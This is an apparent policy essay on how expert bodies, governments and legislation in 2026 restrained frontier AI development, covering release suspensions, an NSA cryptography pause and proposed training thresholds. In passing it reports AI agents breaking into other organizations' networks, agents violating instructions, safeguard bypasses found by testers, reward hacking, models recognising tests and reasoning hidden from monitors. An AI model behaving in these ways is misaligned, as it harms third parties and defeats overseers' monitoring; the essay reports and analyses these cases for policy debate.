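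Delays had real drawbacks, however. As Amodei argued, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of any lead. OpenAI said its September halt had "a real competitive cost", and its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) suggested in August that a public company making OpenAI's move would see a strong market reaction. Anthropic had been public for 11 days when it announced its delay, and its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors evidently did not punish the company for waiting.

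The self-interest of a company that is ahead also explains OpenAI's pauses less well than Anthropic's. OpenAI stopped after its agents had attacked other organizations, when continuing could have brought lawsuits or government intervention. Any company in that position would have had the same self-interest in stopping, whether or not it was ahead.

Anthropic had held back once before, when it was not the market leader. It finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but did not release it then, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. Anthropic probably gave up a lot of money by waiting, and by the test used for the other cases, OpenAI had bypassed its restraint within months.

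Amodei believes that a leading company can get others to adopt better safety practices, although he accepts that staying ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that staying ahead encourages rivals both to build superintelligence sooner and to match Anthropic's safety standards, which he considers far too low. Since Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence from leading is worth the extra speed.

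Restraint can reduce the danger even when it serves the leader's interests. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did so, although he gave up little. But such restraint may end when the leader's position changes. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if its safety work is not good enough by January. Extending it would be much harder if a competitor released a stronger model in December, and under Anthropic's current rules neither METR nor the Trust could make that decision for him.

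## Government and international advisers on AI

Unlike METR or a worried employee, a government can stop an AI company that wants to continue. By 2026, several governments and the United Nations had expert bodies to advise them on advanced AI. In the summer and autumn of that year, the US government got AI companies to hold back at least three times. But the requests came from security officials and political offices, and the expert bodies seem to have played only a supporting role.

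### Five bodies and what they have said

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the broadest membership. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), its 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with at most two from any country. Each year they must write one summary report that is relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". They present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days, and no government has to respond. The resolution gives the panel no right to see unreleased models and excludes military uses of AI from its remit. The panel therefore can't examine arguments about a rival's military power, which governments often cite when they overrule advice to hold back.

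The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first report, warned on July 1 that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already violate them. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

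The panel warns of catastrophe, but its governance chapter contains no proposal to limit training. In that chapter, the panel favors a mix of binding laws and voluntary commitments, and calls for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, possibly hosted by the UN. A government could accept the warning in full and still conclude that it should build advanced AI first, because it would be more careful than its rivals. Elsewhere the panel points out that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

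Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated people to advise its writers, who review existing research and make no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition, for example, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk acting too early or too late, and it leaves the choice to them.

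Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act lets the EU's scientific panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The panel needs reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union, or that the model belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most capable models. The alert must state the facts and the reasons.

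The Commission may then demand documents from the developer and test the model, with outside experts if it chooses. If the danger is serious enough, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An alert could lead to a halt, but the Commission does not have to act. Its power to withdraw a model covers only the European market, so a developer could probably comply and keep using the model in its own laboratory in California. Besides issuing alerts, the panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer on its behalf.

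The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release, with access that developers grant voluntarily. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, traces this access to agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026, when CAISI said it had carried out 40 evaluations. Its public work is mostly test results, such as its September 2025 report that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier to hijack than American ones.

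Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation. When the British government founded the institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator, and the institute leaves release decisions to the developers. It probably has more access to the models than any other body outside the companies except CAISI. In December 2025 it reported that it found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The finding is serious, but an official could use it to argue for better safeguards, for a delay, or for accepting that no safeguard is perfect.

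| Body | Whom it advises | Access to unreleased models | Degree of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | UN member states | No right of access | Free to disregard; nobody has to reply |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The governments that back it | No right of access | Free to disregard; nobody has to reply |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Can ask the Commission to request information | Free to disregard, but an alert can start an investigation |
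| CAISI | The US government and developers | Voluntary agreements | Free to disregard |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government and developers | Voluntary agreements | Free to disregard |

All five have the weakest of the four degrees of authority. None can impose a binding cap or withhold consent, and none has a comply-or-explain rule like the one for Britain's carbon budgets. CAISI and the British institute may give blunter advice in private than they publish, so the lack of a public recommendation to stop doesn't prove that nobody made one.

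Laws that could force a halt are also rare. Perez surveyed forty AI laws and policies in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system.

### Why the experts leave policy out

The main reason to keep scientific panels out of policy is that rival governments can then accept the same facts. The UN panel has two members each from the United States and China and one from Russia. They could agree that nobody knows how to keep control of highly autonomous AI, but could hardly have agreed on which country should stop training first. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, the co-chairs called their report a common baseline that governments everywhere can draw on.

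An advisory panel that stays out of policy also keeps its scientists within their expertise and gives hostile officials less to attack. Its members are therefore less likely to face a security hearing like Oppenheimer's.

The disadvantage of only describing a risk is that a minister can welcome the report and carry on without having to refuse anything. If the panel recommended a halt, the minister would have to accept or publicly reject it. Even a comply-or-explain rule would have no effect on a report that only describes a risk, since there would be no advice to depart from.

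Climate policy gets around this problem by dividing the work between two kinds of body. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is also supposed to avoid prescribing policy. In 2018 it estimated that limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. The following year Britain's Climate Change Committee used that evidence to recommend a national target of net zero by 2050, and the government adopted it. AI has two bodies like the panel, but none of the five turns evidence into a recommended limit, as the committee does.

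The 2018 estimate also suggests that a panel with a non-prescriptive mandate can still say what a policy would achieve, without saying whether to adopt it. For example, it could estimate how much a joint one-year pause would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and describe what inspectors would need to see.

### Two releases held back

According to Perez, an executive order President Trump issued in early June 2026 states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. A week later, his administration took an AI model off the market.

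Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It was the same model as Mythos 5, but with filters that diverted risky requests to a weaker model. Only selected organizations could use Mythos 5. The export controls of June 12 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

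Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no details, but that the government seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also noted that the US government and the British institute had helped to test the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

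Anthropic had a good argument, because the British institute had found holes in every system it tested. But the officials may have known something their testers had missed, and outsiders can't judge because the officials published no finding. Perez reports that Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique before access returned. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users had the models back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

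The halt lasted 19 days. There is little doubt about its cause, because Anthropic clearly would not have stopped otherwise, so it is easier to interpret than most of the year's pauses. But it restricted the use of a finished model and left Anthropic free to train the next one.

Two weeks after the government intervened with Anthropic, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported on June 26, in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that OpenAI had agreed and that customers needed government clearance to use the models.

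No law required OpenAI to limit its initial release of GPT-5.6, but it could see from Anthropic's experience what might happen if it refused. According to The National (2026), OpenAI said it did not want such rollouts to become permanent, but called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI then tested the models, with OpenAI's technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and that the administration dropped the restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9.

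In this case an expert body probably did affect a release, by helping to end the restraint. This is useful because a government that can get a quick, credible answer from its testers has less reason to keep a harmless model off the market, and a company has less reason to resist the next request.

### A petition and an accord

The July employee petition, "Pacing the Frontier", made a broader request than any official body had. It warned of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing the automated development of AI. By September it had 1,293 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

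Altman did not sign the petition, but he said on the day of its release that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reported that he wanted this to happen without giving any company control of the rules and without looking like "collusion among the frontier labs". A government can help with that because it can ask every company for the same thing at once.

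Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, and on September 29 he vowed not to "stifle" AI, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The same day, he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should check the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

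This could be an improvement for companies that lacked some of these layers, but the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord also calls for companies to find and fix problems while they continue, which is quite different from what the petitioners wanted. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks took it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, so both men can claim it supports their view.

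### The pause in cryptography research

While Trump was telling companies to police themselves, his officials were already discussing a more specific restraint with them. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

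VandeHei wrote on December 6 that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The next day, a Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two anonymous sources who said all three had. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

This request is the closest publicly known case to a government asking AI companies not to develop a capability. Earlier requests concerned who could use a finished model, but this one stopped research inside the companies. It covered only one narrow field, and the companies could keep improving their models in every other way. A model that gets better at mathematics in general will also get better at finding weaknesses in codes, so the pause may limit the use of this ability more than its growth.

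The NSA is considering stricter rules, Geo News reported. Under them, people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies might have to limit what their customers can do, and the agency might see any important discovery first. Altman supports a strong government role. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide who sees what.

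Critics doubt that it can work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans cannot, and said that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the anonymous sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Some foreign cryptographers could also lose access to their own work if it is classified. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs and eventually failed.

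The NSA also has a stake in the advice it gives, because it breaks codes and would gain from seeing new attacks before anyone else. The danger is still real, since a working attack could expose banks and hospitals long before they can change their systems. But the agency's stake is a reason for some other body to check its judgment, and the secrecy makes that difficult.

The cryptography pause may be part of a larger pattern. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He approves of this, though he compares it to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the public record understates how often the US government restrained AI in 2026. Outsiders would also be unable to tell which experts the government listened to, or whether the rejected models came back a few weeks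 later under another name.

### Why some requests worked

| Request | Made by | Addressed to | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The Commerce Department, by order | Anthropic | Both models unavailable to customers for 19 days |
| GPT-5.6, June | Two White House offices | OpenAI | Approved customers only for about two weeks |
| Tools for slowing AI, July | More than 1,000 AI company employees | The US government | A September accord without a way to slow development |
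| Code-breaking research, autumn | The NSA | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Work paused, at Anthropic since October |

The companies did what the government asked, even when it had no clear legal power to require it. Perez notes that the June directive to Anthropic is unpublished and that nobody has stated its legal basis. A company that depends on the government for contracts, export licenses and goodwill has strong reasons not to challenge such a directive in court over a delay of a few weeks. The UN panel, by contrast, could not reward or penalize companies.

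The successful requests were also narrow. Each concerned particular models or one field of research, and officials could connect it to a familiar threat, such as hackers or foreign spies. A company could see what it had to do and, for the two releases, what would end the restriction. The petition asked for an international system that nobody had designed yet, so Trump could decline or ignore it without rejecting any specific proposal.

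Competition mattered less than one might expect. Anthropic's best models were unavailable for 19 days while OpenAI's stayed on sale, but Anthropic complied because the order left it little choice. The cryptography request put less competitive pressure on the companies because it reached the three American leaders together, so none had to fear that the others would use the time to get ahead. Their researchers still complained, which suggests that the companies would not all have stopped on their own.

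Trump's opposition to a general slowdown evidently did not stop his officials from restraining AI when they saw a particular threat to national security. Advisers might therefore do better with a president like Trump if they can name the specific attack that a model would make possible. That case is harder to make for the next capability tier as a whole, because the danger of people losing control of AI doesn't involve a foreign spy, and a halt would cost the companies far more than two weeks of sales.

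### China and the call for a global framework

Restraint by American companies does little good if Chinese companies continue to build more capable systems. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for AI to remain under human control and opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters.

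These positions are compatible with a joint limit on dangerous AI, provided that it does not lock in an American lead. That condition is difficult to meet because Amodei recommended coordinated pacing partly on the grounds that the United States would stay ahead, and a Chinese official could reasonably see this as the kind of arrangement the 2023 initiative opposes. China has also said little officially about which capabilities its own companies should leave undeveloped, so its statements are better evidence of what it would refuse than of what it would accept.

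The United States and China have agreed on at least one limit on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably easier to agree on because neither country had to give up any AI system.

An incident hotline between Washington and Beijing addresses a different danger. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the US government could use the hotline to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. That might prevent a crisis, but it would not slow either country's research. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

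UN Secretary-General António Guterres has been freer to give advice than his scientific panel. When the panel published its report in July, he told governments "do not wait", UN News reported. On November 23 he called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. This proposal falls short of advising anyone not to build the next model.

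The panel's next annual report is due before governments meet in New York in May 2027, about halfway to Guterres's deadline. In the session that opens that September, the General Assembly may then decide whether to continue the panel.

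## Proposals to give AI advice legal force

Three American states had passed safety laws for frontier developers by the end of 2026, but none lets an expert stop a training run. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe outside evaluators' role in it.

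California's SB 53 does not require a developer to wait if an evaluator says its next model is too dangerous to train. In effect, it sets a comply-or-explain rule for a framework the developer writes itself. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking that framework, so a promise in it to halt after such a finding has some legal weight. But the developer may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

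New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and places similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Under the ban, an evaluator's written objection could have been damaging evidence against a developer that released the model anyway.

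Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state. These auditors will have a legal right of access, whereas METR has access to Anthropic only by invitation. However, an annual audit could easily come months after a training run that the auditor would have questioned.

### How each proposal would produce a halt

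*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five principles for federal legislation in Amodei's November essay. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would admit embedded evaluators. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the danger to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure so that they don't make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That would be an improvement on the June order against Anthropic, which came without a published finding.

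The testers would still be advisers under this plan, because the agency would decide. Amodei's other two principles would restrain companies whether or not an expert objected. One would limit how fast AI can improve itself, perhaps by making a company wait before it uses a much stronger model to build its successor. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes him as referring to a wait of more than 60 days, over four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The other principle would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

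Amodei also thinks that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits, a position Mowshowitz strongly supports. Without that protection, even advice that companies are free to ignore could have some force. If a panel had warned against a model that later caused harm, the victims could cite the warning to argue that the company had failed to take reasonable care.

Altman and Brockman's thresholds would make stopping the default. The developer would have to persuade someone to let it continue, though they did not say whom, while in 1949 the advisers had to persuade Truman to stop. A week before Altman and Brockman's proposal, Pachocki (2026) had argued for a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and suggested that each company adopt the limits individually. If each company also judges its own safeguards, an outside expert who objects has no more power than under SB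 53.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026. By their account, it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a review process. People who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". An expert board would advise the agency. The board would have no more formal authority than Oppenheimer's committee, but because development would already have stopped, the agency could follow cautious advice by doing nothing.

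Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Casar has suggested a narrower bill against AI improving itself, which he hopes some Republicans would support.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Thousands of people signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The ban would give scientists a collective veto, because it would continue for as long as they disagreed. The statement does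 not define consensus. If a law defined it as agreement by 90 percent of a 40-member panel, five dissenters could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

Some researchers would rather enforce a slowdown through computing power, which is easier to measure than danger. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent for research that makes its models more capable and 19 percent for serving customers. They suggest capping the research share at 15 percent. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year's delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to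 set up something more durable.

A panel with power over the cap could lower it in steps, down to zero if necessary, while companies kept selling their existing models. But companies would have a strong incentive to relabel capabilities research as other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave real capabilities research uncounted. The most secure rule would count everything an AI company does, but then a company would gain nothing by moving its computers to safety research.

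In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban any training that used more than 10^24 computer operations. That is a hundredth of the amount at which California's law begins to apply. The ban would cover every model above the limit, whether or not anyone had found it dangerous, and inspectors would monitor all large groups of advanced chips.

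### One recommendation under four rules

In a hypothetical example, a company called Larch plans to start training its next model on March 1. On February 1, a panel of twelve experts votes 9 to 3 that Larch should wait six months, because nobody can yet tell whether the model would learn to evade monitoring. Larch's closest American rival will be ready to start a similar run on July 1.

| Rule | Who can overrule the panel | How fast | Cost of overruling | Likely bypass |
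|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report that Larch may ignore | Larch's chief executive | The same day | Leaks, resignations, possible lawsuits later | None needed |
| Comply or explain | Larch's chief executive | A week or two, to write the reasons | Public criticism, and a fine for false statements | Hide the main reasons as trade secrets |
| Binding cap set by the panel | A court or Congress | Weeks for a court, months or years for Congress | A public legal or political fight | Stay under the cap with better methods, or train abroad |
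| License that needs the panel's consent | Congress; a court can usually only order a new review | Months or years | The same, with Larch unable to start in the meantime | Present the run as an update to a licensed model |

If Larch voluntarily waits until September 1, its rival will start two months earlier. Larch's chief executive might believe everything in the report and still refuse to wait for this reason. A binding cap would also prevent the rival from starting on July 1. Both could then start on September 1, so Larch would lose its four-month lead but not fall behind. Larch would still prefer no cap, but it has much less to fear from a binding one than from waiting alone.

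A comply-or-explain rule would probably not stop Larch, but it would give the panel a chance to reply, which Oppenheimer's committee never had. The rule would also have to forbid Larch from beginning while the panel was still deliberating, because otherwise the company could start early and explain later.

The license is the strictest of the four because the run cannot go ahead if the panel says nothing. If the panel is short of members or slow, Larch has to wait even though no one has found its model dangerous. An official who dislikes AI could also quietly block it by leaving panel seats empty.

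Both binding rules would need an emergency exception for situations such as when a foreign company seems about to train a much stronger model. The law could let the President send Congress and the panel a written finding and then suspend the halt for 60 days, which would make the halt a conditional restraint. Presidents might use the exception routinely, on evidence as thin as Senator McMahon's in 1949. The law could reduce this risk by requiring evidence of what the rival has done, not just of what it could do.

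### Where to draw the line

A cap or a license requirement applies only to models above some threshold, so the law's effect depends mostly on how it defines the capability tier. Larch could avoid either rule by training an equally dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

Current laws mostly use thresholds based on the number of operations, the arithmetic steps computers perform during training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California and New York use 10^26. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, which is a big advantage for a rule about planned training runs.

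Training computation used to be a reasonable guide to a model's capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of that computation when the EU drafted its AI law, and more pre-training reliably produced stronger models. Developers now also get large gains from reinforcement learning, artificial training data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Regulators often leave some of the computation used for these methods out of the total.

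In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. SB 53 already counts reinforcement learning toward its total, so better accounting would not put these models over the threshold. They fell below it mainly because developers have learned to do more with less computation. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier below 10^26 without slowing its research. A panel with authority only above that threshold would have had no authority over most of Anthropic's releases in 2026.

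Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. But Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, far too many for one panel to examine closely. They found that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would cover only about 15 new models a year. Kaplan's disclosure is a problem for a moving threshold too, since an efficient developer could fall below it as easily as a fixed one.

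Pachocki would set the threshold using perplexity, the text-prediction score that OpenAI favors. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity saturates more slowly than ordinary tests, and developers can calculate it before reinforcement learning starts. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thought it much better than computing power alone because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

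*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit, including that it misses what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. The table compares four OpenAI models, using OpenAI's figures for loss and Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score.

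| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to about 140.

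Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with little sacrifice. For example, they could change how they finish pre-training and recover the ability later. Customers wouldn't complain, because they don't pay for low loss. To lower a score on the capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

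He also worries that a limit on loss would encourage companies to build smaller base models and train them harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests, the largest of four recent models misbehaved least, scoring 2.67 compared with 3.19 for the smallest. Kaplan admits this is weak evidence, because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was in a test. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pre-training will do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it.

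Kaplan's company has an interest in which measure the law adopts, but his argument about reinforcement learning is convincing because it rests partly on OpenAI's own data. The two companies also measure loss on different text and in different units, so a common limit would require them to use the same test. A regulator could keep a secret collection of text and have embedded evaluators run the test on it.

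Any fixed number might also go out of date before it became law. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. An unreleased OpenAI model from November had a loss 0.029 lower than that of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model. An improvement of that size would have taken about 16 months at the old rate but takes about ten weeks at the new one. Congress seldom passes anything that quickly, so a workable law would have to let an agency or panel change the number.

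Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capability index, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants more attention to AI's share of the development work and to whether monitoring is improving. These measures are closer to what people fear than loss is, but nobody can take them before the model exists. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are increasingly hard to measure.

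Lawmakers could also set limits too late because they see only released models. Anthropic's strongest public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the index, while an internal model from November scored 186.3. A legislator who set the limit at 180 to stop the next tier would have acted after a model had already passed it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines the systems it forbids in words rather than numbers, prohibiting any system with any one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release described current models as able to automate research. Read literally, the bill would therefore ban models already in use, which people who want a lower limit may not object to. But a company could not know in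 advance which of its models were legal, and the penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

The most promising approach may be to use a crude measure to decide which companies must report and better measures to decide what must stop. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended something similar, in which the amount of computation would trigger scrutiny and tests would then inform the choice of safeguards. For Larch, this could mean registering the run in advance, showing its loss to evaluators after pre-training, and passing tests at several points during reinforcement learning. The panel could stop the run at any of these checkpoints. But Larch would already have spent a great deal of money by the first one, a problem Justice Douglas saw in the Fermi 1 reactor permit.

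### Who should decide, and who pays for mistakes

Many people will object that unelected experts should not decide how far a technology may go. A binding cap would let a dozen specialists overrule a president on a question that involves jobs, medicine and war as well as computer science. Supporters can reply that unelected executives make these decisions now. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Congress could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the panel to judge whether a training run exceeds it. This division is sensible, but the scientists of 1949 could not separate their technical judgment from their views about war, and a panel that estimates the chance of losing control of AI will have the same trouble.

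Companies might also capture the panel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Gyges that METR is a weak check on Anthropic and thinks such monitoring fails without government enforcement. He expects evaluators who sit beside much better-paid employees to eventually apply for jobs at the company. He also criticized Amodei in September for trusting the industry to regulate itself. Amodei has since written that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution, and a government power to block training would be a real constraint on Anthropic.

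Karpf's point about pay still applies. A law could fund evaluators through a levy on developers, assign them at random and bar them from working for those companies for several years afterwards. That restriction might discourage good candidates, since few other employers need the same skills. Giving the panel more power would also make companies and politicians more tempted to capture it. The dismissal of the US vaccine committee showed that politicians can do this too.

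False alarms would also harm people, including patients waiting for a treatment. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within a decade. Even the balanced panel in the earlier example warned against more safe projects than dangerous ones.

Companies could keep using their existing models for medical research during a halt, so the halt would delay only the extra benefit of the next model. Each halt could expire after six months unless the panel renewed it and gave reasons. That would limit the harm from a false alarm, but a developer might wait six months without fixing anything. A better rule would end the halt when the developer passes a specified test and set a deadline for the panel to judge the result.

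### Competitors at home and abroad

Antitrust law limits what companies can agree to do together unless a statute permits it. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to produce less is a classic violation. Good intentions may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected this defense.

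In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Most antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

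Pachocki's suggestion that each company adopt limits individually would reduce the antitrust risk, because a company is free to slow down on its own. But companies that announce matching limits within days of one another could still be sued. A statute would solve the problem better, since a company that obeys the law has not made an agreement with its competitors. The antitrust objection is therefore a good reason to be careful about voluntary pacts and to favor legislation.

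However, American statutes cannot bind Chinese developers. Amodei would combine limits at home with stronger export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He would also block Chinese companies from using data centers remotely, better protect model weights, and crack down on distillation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal.

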